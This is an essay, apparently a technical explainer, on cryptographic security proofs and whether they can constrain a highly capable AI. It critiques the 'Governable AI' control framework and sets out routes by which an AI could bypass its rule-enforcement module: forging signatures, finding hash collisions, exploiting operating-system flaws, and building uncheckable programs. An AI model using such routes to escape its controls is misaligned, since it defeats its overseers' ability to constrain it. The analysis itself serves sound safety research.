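# Can an AI of unbounded intelligence be constrained by cryptographic assumptions alone?

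## Adversaries, hardness assumptions and what a security proof says

Cryptography is the study of mathematical systems that keep information private and establish who sent it. For most of its history, people judged a cipher by whether skilled codebreakers had failed to break it. Since the 1970s, the field has increasingly relied on proof. A cryptographer defines what an attacker can do and what counts as a break, then proves that no such attacker will succeed, usually assuming that some mathematical problem, such as factoring a large number, is hard. Online banking, web browsing and private messaging all depend on such guarantees.

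The guarantees appeal to anyone worried about controlling a very capable AI system, because a proof about every possible attacker also covers attackers that think of things no human would. Cryptography might therefore keep secrets from an AI of unlimited intelligence, or block actions for which the AI lacks the key. Whether that works depends on what "unlimited" means and on how much of a security guarantee is proved rather than assumed.

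### Encryption, signatures and hash functions

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext that only the holder of a key can decrypt. In its oldest form, the sender and receiver share one secret key. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, proposed using two keys instead. A key-generation procedure takes random bits and outputs a public key, which anyone may use to encrypt, and a secret key, which decrypts. The public key can be listed in a public directory, provided that computing the secret key from it is infeasible. They gave a computation requiring 10^100 instructions as an example of infeasibility.

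Digital signatures also use a key pair. The signer uses the secret key to compute a string that belongs to one particular message. Anyone can check the string with the public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce it. Diffie and Hellman had in mind a dishonest stockbroker who forges orders from clients to cover up unauthorized trades. With signatures, the broker can verify a client's order but can't forge one. Phones likewise install a software update only if the maker's signature is valid.

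Signature schemes usually sign a short fingerprint of the message. A hash function computes this fingerprint by mapping a message of any length to a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Two different messages with the same fingerprint form a collision, which is dangerous because a signature on one message is also valid for the other. Cryptographers therefore want hash functions for which nobody can find a collision.

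In all of these systems, only the keys are secret. The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in the nineteenth century, when an enemy might well steal a cipher device. Diffie and Hellman also assume throughout that the opponent knows the general system. The standard proofs already assume an adversary with this knowledge, so an AI gains no further advantage by reading every design document and every line of the encryption code.

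### The threat model and the security game

A claim that a system is secure means little without a specified attacker. Cryptographers call this attacker the adversary and describe it by what it knows, what it can do and how much it can compute. The threat model is the full description of those powers, the adversary's goals, and whatever the designers assume it cannot do or access.

For ciphers, Diffie and Hellman sorted attacks by what the adversary can see. In a ciphertext-only attack, it has only intercepted ciphertexts. In a known-plaintext attack, it also has many of the matching messages, and in a chosen-plaintext attack, it can submit its own messages and study the results. Chosen-plaintext attacks happen in practice. A military radar identifies friendly aircraft by sending a challenge, which the plane encrypts and returns. Enemy cryptanalysts can send challenges to a plane over their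 territory and collect as many answers as they like.

Cryptographers express a threat model mathematically as a game. In the usual form, given by Shoup (2004), an adversary interacts with a benign party called the challenger, and a particular event counts as a break. The scheme is secure if, for every efficient adversary, the probability of that event is very close to a target, typically 0 or 1/2. The adversary's advantage is the distance between this probability and the target.

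In the signature game, as *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) describes it, the challenger generates a key pair and gives the adversary the public key. The adversary may then ask for signatures on any messages it chooses, and it wins by producing a valid signature on a message it never submitted. The target probability of winning is 0. In the encryption game, the adversary picks two messages of equal length, say "attack" and "defend". The challenger tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and sends the ciphertext, and the adversary guesses which message it was. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the target is 1/2. This standard is demanding, because an adversary breaks the scheme if it can tell the two ciphertexts apart noticeably more often than chance, even if it cannot read a single letter.

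Both games limit only the adversary's computation, not how it thinks. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, describe the adversary of modern cryptography as one employing "arbitrary but computationally bounded strategies". The method is attractive for AI because those strategies can be arbitrary.

There are two ways to make that bound precise. Asymptotic security gives each scheme a security parameter n, roughly the length of the key. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n^3, and every efficient adversary's advantage must be negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. The resulting theorems are clean, but they describe what happens as keys grow and leave open whether a 256-bit key is long enough. Concrete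 security states that every adversary running for at most t steps has an advantage of at most ε, where t and ε are specific numbers. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second takes about a second to perform 2^60 steps and roughly ten trillion years to perform 2^128. The concrete form is better suited to a particular AI on particular hardware, because t can be set from an estimate of what that hardware can compute.

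### One-way functions and P versus NP

Computational security needs functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Diffie and Hellman introduce them through the problem of storing passwords. If a computer keeps a list of its users' passwords, anyone who steals the list can log in as any user. So the computer instead applies a function f to each password and stores only the result. When a user logs in, it applies f to what the user types and compares the result with the stored value. To log in, a thief who has the list must now find an input that f maps to a stored value.

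A function f is one-way if f(x) is easy to compute for every x, but for almost every output y it is infeasible to find any x with f(x) = y. The definition says "any x" because, if a system checks passwords by comparing their outputs under f, a thief can log in with any input that gives the right output. Modern definitions phrase this as a game in which a challenger picks x at random and reveals f(x), and every efficient adversary must have only a negligible chance of finding an input with the same output.

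One of their candidates was exponentiation modulo a prime q, where f(x) is the remainder when a^x is divided by q, for a suitable base a. For a 200-bit prime, computing f takes at most 400 multiplications. The best method Diffie and Hellman knew for reversing it took about 2^100, or 10^30, operations. They acknowledged that they were assuming "for now" that the best known algorithm was close to the best possible. Mathematicians later found much faster methods, so a 200-bit prime is no longer secure. Systems that use this function today need primes of 2,048 bits or more.

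Nobody has proved that any one-way function exists. Such a proof would also show that P and NP differ, which is a famous open question in computer science. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is in P. Breaking a cipher is a problem in NP, because anyone who guesses the key can quickly check the guess. If P equals NP, one-way functions do not exist and public-key cryptography fails, at least asymptotically. Ciphers might still be secure in practice, because an algorithm that took n^100 steps would run in polynomial time but be too slow to break them.

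*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) warned on November 28 that if AI solves P versus NP, "everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets" is at risk. That risk arises only if the answer is that P equals NP. Most researchers expect that they differ, and a proof of that would break nothing. That same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue, the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which researchers had considered a "warmup" since the late 1970s, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

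Even a proof that P differs from NP would not be enough for cryptography, because it would show only that some problems in NP have hard cases, and a cipher needs typical cases to be hard. The knapsack problem, which asks for a subset of n given whole numbers that adds up to a given total, is among the hardest problems in NP. Yet it is easy when the numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the solution is the total written in binary. Diffie and Hellman also give a less obvious easy case. With 100 numbers of 32 bits each, there are 2^100 subsets, but so many of them share the same total that a search succeeds after about 2^38 tries on average.

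So cryptographers assume hardness. The textbook by Katz and Lindell makes it a principle to state every unproved assumption precisely and to assume as little as possible. As for how the numbers get chosen, *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013) describes the common practice, which is to conjecture that a well-studied problem is exactly as hard as the best known attack makes it look. For RSA, a widely used public-key scheme whose key contains a large number N, one such hypothesis puts the cost of breaking it at

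C · e^(1.923 · (log N)^(1/3) · (log log N)^(2/3))

steps, where C is a constant. This is the running time of the fastest general factoring method that anyone has published. The evidence for the hypothesis is that many able people have looked for something better and not found it. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls the assumptions behind public-key encryption "shaky", and during 2026 AI models did find better attacks on schemes that experts had already examined.

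### How a reduction works

A cryptographer who assumes that a problem is hard still has to show that breaking the scheme is as hard as solving the problem. This is done with a reduction, a proof that any successful attack on the scheme could be turned into a solution to the problem.

Diffie and Hellman give a very short proof that any cipher secure against known-plaintext attacks yields a one-way function. They fix one message and let f map each key to the encryption of that message under that key. Anyone who could invert f could work out a key from a single message and its ciphertext, which is a known-plaintext attack. The argument also explains why nobody has proved an ordinary cipher secure outright. Such a proof would establish that one-way functions exist, and therefore that P ≠ NP.

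Rogaway works through a fuller case, the practice of signing a message's hash instead of the message, which extends a scheme that can sign only short strings to long messages. Let A be any adversary that forges signatures in the extended scheme. The proof wraps A in a larger program that acts as the challenger, answers A's requests for signatures and records the messages. Eventually A outputs a forgery, which consists of a message X that it never submitted and a valid signature on the hash of X. If that hash matches the hash of a recorded message, the program has two different messages with the same hash, which is a collision. If it matches none, the underlying scheme never signed that hash, so the program has a forgery against the underlying scheme. Either way, the program has broken something we assumed was secure. The advantage of A is therefore at most the advantage of one explicit collision-finder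 plus that of one explicit forger against the underlying scheme.

The wrapper needs only A's output, so the argument applies whether A is a student's script or an AI whose reasoning no human could follow. But the conclusion depends on collisions being hard to find, so it does not constrain an adversary that can find them.

Many reductions also lose efficiency. Suppose an adversary can request a billion signatures, about 2^30, and the wrapper can use the forgery only if it guesses in advance which request will matter. The wrapper then succeeds about once in 2^30 attempts, so it has to run the adversary about that many times to solve the hard problem once. If an attack on the scheme takes T steps, the reduction solves the hard problem in about 2^30 × T steps.

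If the hard problem needs 2^128 steps, then 2^30 × T must be at least 2^128, so T is at least 2^98. The proof therefore guarantees only 98 bits of security for the scheme, although it assumes 128 bits for the problem. An attack of 2^98 steps would take ten thousand years on the machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, or ten years on a thousand such machines, whereas 2^128 steps would take the single machine ten trillion years. The proof doesn't rule out such an attack, but it doesn't show that one exists either. A cautious designer can make up for the loss with a larger problem, one believed to need 2^158 steps, but keys become longer and computation slower. Designers often accept the gap instead, because they think it reflects a weakness in the proof and not in the scheme. That has been reasonable against human attackers, but it is harder to justify against an adversary that might be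 much better than those designers at finding attacks.

### Three readings of unbounded intelligence

"Unbounded intelligence" may mean unlimited computation, unlimited insight or complete knowledge, and how far cryptography can constrain an AI depends on which is meant.

An adversary with unlimited computation can run any algorithm for any length of time, so it can break any public-key scheme by exhaustive search. Key generation is a public procedure that turns random bits, say 256 of them, into a key pair. The adversary runs this procedure on each of the 2^256 possible strings until it produces the public key it wants to attack. The search must succeed because the owner's keys came from one of these strings. The adversary may find a different string that yields the same public key, but the attack still works, because a correct scheme decrypts properly with any secret key that the procedure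 outputs alongside that public key. With a signature scheme, the adversary can then sign in the owner's name, and no verifier could tell. Longer keys make the search longer but do not prevent it. Diffie and Hellman recognized this when they proposed public-key cryptography, and wrote that "a straightforward search" would solve the problem.

Secrecy can survive an adversary with unlimited computing power if the adversary lacks the information needed to determine the secret. Diffie and Hellman's example is the ciphertext XMD, from a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. It could stand for "now", "and", "the" or many other words, and no amount of computation will show which, because the ciphertext doesn't contain the answer. This is called information-theoretic security. One-time pads achieve it for messages of any length by using a random key as long as the message,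 and secret sharing achieves it by splitting a secret among several holders. With computational security, a typical ciphertext under a short key does contain enough information to determine both the message and the key, and the only protection is the amount of computation needed to work them out.

No physical machine has unlimited computation. At 10^18 steps a second, searching through 2^256 strings would take more than 10^50 years, and cleverness does not speed up a blind search. A more realistic worry is an adversary with unlimited insight, which knows the best algorithm for every problem but can run only as many steps as its hardware allows. Whether a public-key scheme survives this adversary depends on whether the particular problem behind it is truly hard, which nobody knows. Even the best algorithm is too slow if the problem is hard and the key is large enough, but the adversary can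 break the scheme at once if there is a fast algorithm that humans have missed. The existence of one-way functions might not settle the question, because public-key encryption also requires that the holder of the secret key can easily undo what everyone else finds infeasible to undo, and nobody has shown that one-way functions alone are enough to provide this.

Diffie and Hellman called a function quasi one-way if it has an easily computed inverse that nobody, including the designer, can feasibly find. They judged that such a function could replace a true one-way function "with essentially no loss in security". That is right for human opponents, but an opponent with unlimited insight would find the inverse, so the function would offer no protection. We cannot determine from decades of failed attacks whether the functions we use are truly one-way or only quasi one-way.

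A hash function with 256-bit outputs accepts far more messages than it has outputs, so collisions must exist. As Rogaway points out, a short, fast program that prints a collision must then exist too, since the two colliding messages could simply be written into it. No one knows which messages to write, so calling a fixed hash function collision-resistant is a statement about human ignorance. Rogaway's remedy is to phrase each theorem as an explicit method for turning a known attack on the protocol into a collision. This keeps the theorems meaningful for human purposes, but gives no assurance against an adversary that knows everything, including which messages collide.

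*Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* extends the point to standard ciphers and public-key schemes. There is strong evidence that algorithms exist which break AES-128, a very common cipher, in well under 2^128 steps, using the results of enormous computations done beforehand. Nobody can use these algorithms, because the preparation would take far more computation than it saves. An adversary with unlimited insight would have to be given the results, and having them goes well beyond understanding mathematics. Designers can partly defend against this kind of attack by adding a random public key to the hash function and drawing it only after the adversary has fixed its program. No single pair of messages stored in the program will then collide for every key, so the adversary has to compute a collision within its step limit, and security again depends on whether that problem is truly hard.

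Complete knowledge sounds like the mildest of the three powers. The adversary knows the whole design of the system and every flaw in it, but not the secret keys. Kerckhoffs's rule already assumes that the adversary knows the design, but a security proof applies to the scheme on paper, and the machine that runs it may have flaws the proof doesn't cover. In *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, Boneh and Shoup (2016) warn that "a single specification or programming error" can leave the most secure system completely insecure, and that unit testing will not reveal it. Key generation is easy to get wrong. From 2006 to 2008, the Debian operating system shipped a faulty version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, which started from only about 32,000 different random values for keys of a given type and size. Anyone who knew of the fault could generate every possible key pair in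 advance and look up the secret key that matched a given public one. An ordinary computer could finish this exhaustive search, which would need unlimited computation against a sound system.

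## The Governable AI framework and its proof

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published a design called Governable AI for controlling an AI that knows everything about the system around it. They claim that the design is provably safe against an "omniscient adversary with unbounded intelligence". It leaves the AI's reasoning unchanged and puts a small trusted program between the AI and the machinery it operates. The AI may propose any commands, but the program passes on only those that human rules allow. Digital signatures are meant to keep the AI from replacing the rules or the program.

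Wang and colleagues list their assumptions and give a formal proof, so readers can check how much of the safety comes from cryptography.

### The rule module, the signed rules and the trusted hardware

The running example is a self-driving car. The AI runs on one computer and decides where to go. A second computer, the controller, runs the rule enforcement module. The module receives each command c from the AI and the car's current state s, such as its speed. It applies a rule set r and sends the result to the steering and brakes. It can pass the command on, correct it, or replace it with "no operation". For example, one rule limits the steering angle to a maximum that depends on the car's speed. If the AI's command exceeds that maximum, the module sets the angle to the maximum instead.

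Transport specialists would draft the rules for cars in something close to ordinary language, and a public authority would approve them. An interpreter translates the text into a restricted formal language without recursion or randomness. Every rule then amounts to a decision tree or a similar structure, which software can analyze completely.

An official signs the finished rules on an offline terminal. A chip inside a USB device generates the private key and never exports it, so the terminal sends the chip a hash of the rules and the chip returns a signature. The controller stores the matching public key and loads a rule file only if its signature is valid. For important decisions, the design can require signatures from any M of N authorized people.

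The controller checks the module's code in the same way. It contains a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that helps a computer verify its software as it starts up. Changing even one byte of the module's code changes its hash, so the old signature no longer matches and the controller does not run it. The operating system, which the chip also protects, gives only the module access to the steering and brakes.

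### Three assumptions and a definition

The safety claim depends on three assumptions, which the authors label H1 to H3:

- **H1:** The AI and the critical application run on physically separate devices.
- **H2:** The AI attacks only through software and networks, never through the hardware. An AI that used a robot to solder the car's control circuits to its own output port would fall outside the model.
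- **H3:** Humans can write rules that cover the known and foreseeable risks.

Wang and colleagues in effect define infinite intelligence as complete knowledge with limited computation. They need the limit because an AI without it could recover the signing keys by exhaustive search and then sign any rules it liked. To show that the limit is harmless in practice, they calculate how long such a search would take.

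### How long an exhaustive search takes

Suppose each of 8 billion people owns a computer with 128 cores running at 3 GHz, and every core tests one key per clock cycle. Together they test about 3 × 10^21 keys a second (8 × 10^9 × 128 × 3 × 10^9). A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, about 1.16 × 10^77, and a search has to try half of them on average. The search therefore takes about 1.88 × 10^55 seconds, or 6 × 10^47 years, compared with the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10^10 years.

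Faster computers would shorten the search, but they would still need energy. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains that an operation is logically irreversible if its output does not determine its inputs. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer related such operations to a minimum release of heat. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space, that is about 2.6 × 10^-23 joules. A machine that used this much energy at each step would need about 3 × 10^54 joules just to count to 2^256, before testing a single key. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so the count would use all of its output for about 2.5 × 10^20 years.

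Schneier (2009), in *The Doghouse*, repeats a version of this argument from a 1996 textbook. The sun's energy output over a year would run an ideal 187-bit counter through all its values, and the energy of a typical supernova would do the same for a 219-bit counter. Schneier concludes that searching for a 256-bit key will remain infeasible "until computers are built from something other than matter".

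That conclusion is a little too strong. Landauer's bound applies only to irreversible steps, and Bennett (2011) writes in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that a suitable machine could in principle perform reversible steps without dissipating this minimum energy. Counting is reversible, because each number determines the one before it. The energy figure therefore applies to machines that discard information, as today's computers do. Bremermann's limit, a theoretical cap on the speed of computation, doesn't rule out the search either. It allows about 1.36 × 10^50 bits a second per kilogram, so a computer with the mass of the Earth could perform 2^256 operations in under three minutes. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, but that obstacle is partly one of engineering, not of physics alone.

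A more concrete shortcut is Grover's algorithm, which lets a quantum computer search N possibilities in about √N steps. It would find a 256-bit key for the cipher AES in about 2^128 steps, according to *An Economic Model for Quantum Key-Recovery Attacks against Ideal Ciphers* (2020). The mathematician Christof Zalka proved that no quantum algorithm does better when the cipher has no structure to exploit. His proof requires no hardness assumption, so the limit applies even to an adversary with unlimited insight.

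Splitting the search among m quantum computers shortens it by a factor of at most √m, as *Machine-Checked Depth-Constrained Costs for Grover Attacks on AES and SHA-2* (2026) explains. At a billion steps a second, one machine would need about 10^22 years to take 2^128 steps, so finishing within a year would require about 10^44 machines.

This is reassuring about ciphers such as AES, but the Governable AI design relies on signatures, whose public keys have a great deal of structure. Wang and colleagues name three signature schemes: RSA with 3,072-bit keys, Ed25519 and ECDSA. Factoring the large number in an RSA public key is much faster than trying private keys one after another. The best known attacks by ordinary computers on all three schemes, at their usual key sizes, take roughly 2^128 steps. The imaginary fleet of 8 billion computers would need about 3.5 billion years if each core performed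 one step per cycle. That is still far too long for an attack to be practical, but it is shorter than the paper's figure by a factor of more than 10^38.

A large quantum computer would be a much greater threat because it could run Shor's algorithm, which factors numbers and solves the problem behind elliptic-curve schemes such as Ed25519 and ECDSA. *On the Practical cost of Grover for AES Key Recovery* (Sarah D., 2024) cites estimates of 8 hours to break 2,048-bit RSA with 20 million physical qubits, and a day to break 256-bit ECDSA with 13 million. More recent estimates are lower. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, calculates that breaking even AES-128 with Grover's algorithm would take about 4 × 10^23 times as much quantum computation as breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key with Shor's.

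Replacing these signatures with schemes designed to resist quantum computers would protect against Shor's algorithm. The key-search calculation still would not prove the new schemes secure, because it measures only how much work one very slow attack takes. An adversary with unlimited insight would use the fastest attack that exists, and nobody knows how fast that is.

### How the proof reaches its conclusion

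Wang and colleagues start their formal proof from three "axiomatic cryptographic theorems", CT1 to CT3, and add H3 and several statements about how the software behaves. The proof contains no key-search calculation. The main premises below use pub for a public key, prv for a private key and REM for the genuine module.

| Premise | Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| CT1 | Pair(prv1, pub) and Pair(prv2, pub) ↔ prv1 = prv2 | Each public key has exactly one private key. |
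| CT2 | Pair(prv, pub) ↔ verify(sign(x, prv), pub) = x | Verifying a signature with the matching key gives back the signed data. |
| CT3 | hash(x) = hash(y) ↔ x = y | Different files have different hashes. |
| L1 | REM(c, r, s) = rectify(c, r, s) | The genuine module corrects commands exactly as designed. |
| L3 | verify(sign(hash(REM), prv¹), pub_REM) = hash(m) | The controller's signature check succeeds for the module m that it loads. |
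| H3 | For some rule set qr and every c and s, rectify(c, qr, s) is in AcceptableCommand(s) | Under good enough rules, every corrected command is acceptable. |

L4 is the counterpart of L3 for the rules, and L2 describes the program that makes signatures.

The proof first derives S1 from CT2 and CT3: if a signature on the hash of x1 verifies as the hash of x2, then x1 and x2 are the same file and the two keys match. Applying S1 to L3 gives S2, which states that the loaded module m is genuine and that the signing key matches the developers' public key. By CT1, the signing key must then be the developers' own (S3). The same reasoning applied to L4 shows that the loaded rules are qr and that the rule-makers signed them (S4 and S5).

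The remaining steps follow by substitution. The genuine module computes the function rectify (S6), so the loaded module does too (S7), and with the loaded rules it computes rectify(c, qr, s) (S8). By H3, the module's output is then acceptable whatever the AI's command c was (S9).

The claim about unbounded intelligence rests on the words "whatever c was", and that part of the argument is sound. If a filter handles every possible command correctly, it doesn't matter how the AI chose its command. The problem is in an earlier step of the proof, the argument that the AI cannot replace the filter.

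### Where forgery drops out of the proof

No real hash function satisfies CT3, because messages outnumber hashes and so collisions must exist. Wang and colleagues allow for an "astronomically small probability" of a collision in their prose, but their formula doesn't include this exception. Probability is also the wrong measure, since an adversary would look for a collision on purpose. One can reasonably assume instead that nobody can find a collision with a feasible amount of computation.

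CT1 contains a slip. It is printed as an "if and only if" statement, and using the same private key as both prv1 and prv2 makes the right side true. The left side must then be true as well, so any private key matches every public key. It follows that all private keys are equal. The intended statement is surely only that two private keys matching the same public key are equal, which is all the proof needs. But uniqueness provides no security, because a public key with exactly one matching private key determines that private key, and only the difficulty of computing it keeps it secret.

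CT2 doesn't describe two of the three signature schemes named in the paper. In Ed25519 and ECDSA, verification takes a message, a signature and a public key, and returns "accept" or "reject", not the signed data. CT2 fits textbook RSA, in which anyone with the public key can undo the signing operation.

A more serious gap is that S1 does not follow from CT2 and CT3. Suppose someone signs the hash of file x1 with the wrong private key. By CT2, verification will not return the hash of x1. But CT2 does not prevent it from returning the hash of some other file, x2, in which case the controller would accept x2. Ruling this out requires assuming that signatures are unforgeable, meaning that nobody without the right key can produce a string that verifies as the hash of a file of their choice. Unforgeability is the main property a signature scheme is supposed to provide.

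L3 and L4 have the same problem. A real controller receives a file and a purported signature, and a hostile AI might have supplied both. In L3, however, the signature is always sign(hash(REM), prv¹), the output of the proper signing procedure applied to the genuine module, so the proof doesn't cover forged signatures. It also doesn't include an adversary, running time or probability, so its argument is the same for an AI with a laptop as for one with unlimited computation.

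In their engineering analysis, Wang and colleagues cite unforgeability under chosen-message attack, the property defined by the signature game, as a reason to trust their signature tools, but they don't use it in the proof.

Repairing the argument would be routine, because Rogaway works through the hash-then-sign reduction it needs. The reduction would apply to any AI that runs for at most t steps and tries to get the controller to load an altered module or altered rules. The AI's chance of success is at most the advantage of one explicit collision-finder plus the advantages of two explicit forgers, one for the developers' key and one for the rule-makers' key.

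This would be a proper security theorem. It would cover an AI with complete knowledge, provided that forging signatures and finding collisions are hard, but it would guarantee nothing against an AI with unlimited computation. Requiring M of N signatures wouldn't help, since an AI that could compute one private key from a public key could compute all of them. Messages can be authenticated without any hardness assumption, but both sides must then share a secret, and this controller holds only public keys.

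### Unmodified software and correct software

Even an unforgeable signature shows only that a file is the one somebody signed. If the signed module contains a bug, the controller will verify the signature and run the module anyway. Debian's faulty OpenSSL library, described in Section 1, was exactly the software that Debian had released, so a check for tampering would have found nothing wrong.

L1 closes this gap by assuming that the module computes rectify exactly. Wang and colleagues argue that this is realistic because the module has limited inputs and simple logic, so developers can test it exhaustively or verify it formally, by proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. They also propose building it on an established rule engine, such as Drools or NASA's CLIPS. These engines have been used for years, but they are general-purpose systems that do much more than evaluate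 a decision tree. The argument for exhaustive testing depends on the code being small, so a purpose-built module would be easier to verify.

The operating system's security is harder to establish. S9 describes what the module outputs, but no step in the proof shows that the AI can reach the steering only through the module. That claim rests on a separate argument. The AI cannot bypass the module without compromising the operating system, it cannot compromise the operating system without compromising the trusted hardware, and under H2 the hardware protects itself.

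The weakest step is the one from the operating system to the hardware. The security chip can help confirm that the system started with the expected version of Linux, but Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, and researchers regularly find new vulnerabilities in it. An unmodified copy still contains all the flaws of the original, and under the framework's definition, the adversary knows every one of them.

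In a separate project, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between running the right software and getting the right result. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes how they used trusted hardware to prove to users that an AI agent's answers had passed through a particular safety filter. The hardware signs a hash of the filter's code and a hash of the question and answer. The team altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the answer in another 100, and verification detected every change.

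The filter itself was much less reliable, catching only 54% of the unsafe content in a dataset of toxic conversations. A user could therefore receive a harmful answer with a valid proof that the filter had checked it. Jin and colleagues warn that such a proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

### What the rules would have to cover

With the right module running, safety depends on the rules. In words, H3 claims that humans can write rules for known and foreseeable risks. The formal version is far stronger, because it requires a rule set that makes the corrected version of every command acceptable in every state, including states that nobody foresaw. S9 adds almost nothing to this, since once the loaded module and rules are the intended ones, saying that the commands are safe only restates H3.

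The formal version also fails if any state has no acceptable command. A car a few meters from a wall at high speed may be in such a state, since braking, swerving and doing nothing all end in a crash. The rules would have to keep the car out of such states, which means judging each command by where it could lead. H3 guarantees that an adequate rule set exists, but humans might sign a different one. L4 assumes without argument that the signed rules are adequate.

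Driving, the paper's own example, is a difficult case. Wang and colleagues consider many driving rules clear enough to formalize, such as slowing down for obstacles and avoiding sharp turns at speed. But a steering limit that prevents a rollover might also prevent a driver from swerving around a child. A commenter on the LessWrong post *proveably safe self driving cars* made a similar objection to RSS, a published set of formal driving rules. The commenter argued that the system might misread the layout of the road even if its sensors work perfectly, or that an obstruction might force the car to leave the road for a few meters, and concluded that RSS is not close to a formalization of safe driving.

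Stronger cryptography can prove that an action follows a rule, not only who signed it. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an AI agent attach to each action a short proof that the action satisfies a formal policy. The method turns the policy into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. The condition a = b becomes (a − b)^2, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. A rule that payments may go only to account 3 or account 7 becomes (x − 3)^2 × (x − 7)^2, which equals 0 exactly when x is 3 or 7. A cryptographic proof system can then convince a verifier that the result is 0 without the verifier repeating the computation. But Gabbay notes that a certificate doesn't show that the policy is the right one. A payment to account 7 would have a valid certificate even if the account belonged to a thief.

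A module can check a steering angle in a fixed number of steps. Checking is harder when the AI's output is a program, as it often is for agents that write and run code. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proved that no rulebook backed by machine-checkable evidence can approve exactly those programs that never perform a forbidden action. The proof uses a program that first runs some other computation and performs the forbidden action only if that computation finishes. The program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever, and no procedure can confirm this for every computation that does. In one example, the computation searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Certifying that program as safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which is an open problem.

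This theorem doesn't refute H3, because the rule module can reject safe programs as well as unsafe ones. But any rulebook of n bits that never approves an unsafe program must also fail to approve some safe program of about n bits. A time limit makes it decidable whether a program is safe, because the checker can run the program until time is up, but a checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that such difficulties were not typical and came from programs built to cause them. This offers little reassurance if the programmer is a hostile AI, which could build such programs deliberately.

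### The map experiment

Wang and colleagues tested a prototype with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to plan a path across a grid in which some squares were road and others were impassable. For each grid size, the team generated 10 random maps and tested them 10 times. On its own, the model succeeded 90% of the time on 3×3 maps, 70% on 5×5 maps and 10% on 7×7 maps. With the rule module, it succeeded every time on all three sizes.

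When the model tried to move onto an impassable square, the module blocked the move and returned an explanation, and the model tried again until it made a legal move. Some of the improvement from 10% to 100% may therefore come from the extra attempts and explanations. A test with the same feedback but no enforcement would have separated their effect from that of enforcement.

The task also makes H3 true by design. One rule, to stay on the road, covers everything that can go wrong on the grid, and the module can identify the road squares without error. GPT-4o-mini's errors were planning mistakes rather than attempts to subvert the module, so the success rates are not evidence of how the module would perform against an omniscient opponent.

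The authors also tested the protections around the module. When they altered the module or the rule file, Linux refused to load it, and when another process tried to open the port to the machinery, Linux denied access. These tests show that the authors set up the standard protections correctly, but not that the operating system is free of undiscovered flaws.

### A conditional guarantee

Wang and colleagues claim security only under the stated threat model and cryptographic assumptions, and every proof in cryptography is conditional in this sense. They openly exclude physical attacks, and they write that whether the rules are comprehensive "is not a technical issue" and lies outside the paper's scope.

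That reply answers the complaint that H2 and H3 might fail in practice. It doesn't rescue CT3, which is false of every real hash function, or the step to S1, which doesn't follow from the premises. With the standard reduction in place of those steps, the framework would support a claim of roughly this form:

P(unacceptable command) ≤ P(forgery or collision) + P(bypass of the module) + P(fault in the module) + P(inadequate rules)

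The last two terms are best read as degrees of doubt, since a given module either has a fault or doesn't. Hardness assumptions bound only the first term. For an AI with complete knowledge but limited computation, that term can be tiny, as hoped. But its knowledge would let it find any way around the module, any bug in it and any gap in the rules, so the other three terms depend on how well humans engineered the system and wrote the rules.

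## Secrecy and authentication that survive unlimited computation

An AI with unlimited computation could work out the signing key in the Governable AI design and approve rules of its own. Some older cryptographic methods make no hardness assumption. Suppose a panel of three people approves rules for an AI and sends each decision to a controller like the one in Section 2. The AI can read and alter everything on the network between them. It has unlimited computation and knows the whole design, but not the random keys that the panel and the controller exchanged in person beforehand.

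### Perfect secrecy and the one-time pad

Suppose first that the panel wants to keep a decision secret until it takes effect. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), asked how well a cipher can resist an enemy with "unlimited time and manpower". Like Kerckhoffs, he assumed that the enemy knows the system. The enemy begins with some probability for each possible message. A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext leaves all of those probabilities unchanged:

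P(message | ciphertext) = P(message)

Shannon's smallest example has two messages and two equally likely keys.

| Message | Ciphertext under key A | Ciphertext under key B |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0 | 1 |
| no | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the AI believes there is a 90% chance that the panel will vote yes, and the AI then intercepts a 1. The 1 could come from a yes vote under key B, which had probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or a no vote under key A, which had probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The chance of a yes, given the 1, is 0.45/0.50, which is still 90%.

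The one-time pad does the same for a message of t bits. The key is t random bits, and the sender flips each message bit where the key has a 1. For any message and any ciphertext, exactly one key turns that message into that ciphertext, and that key had probability 1/2^t. Every message is therefore equally likely to produce the ciphertext the AI sees, so the ciphertext gives the AI no evidence for one message over another.

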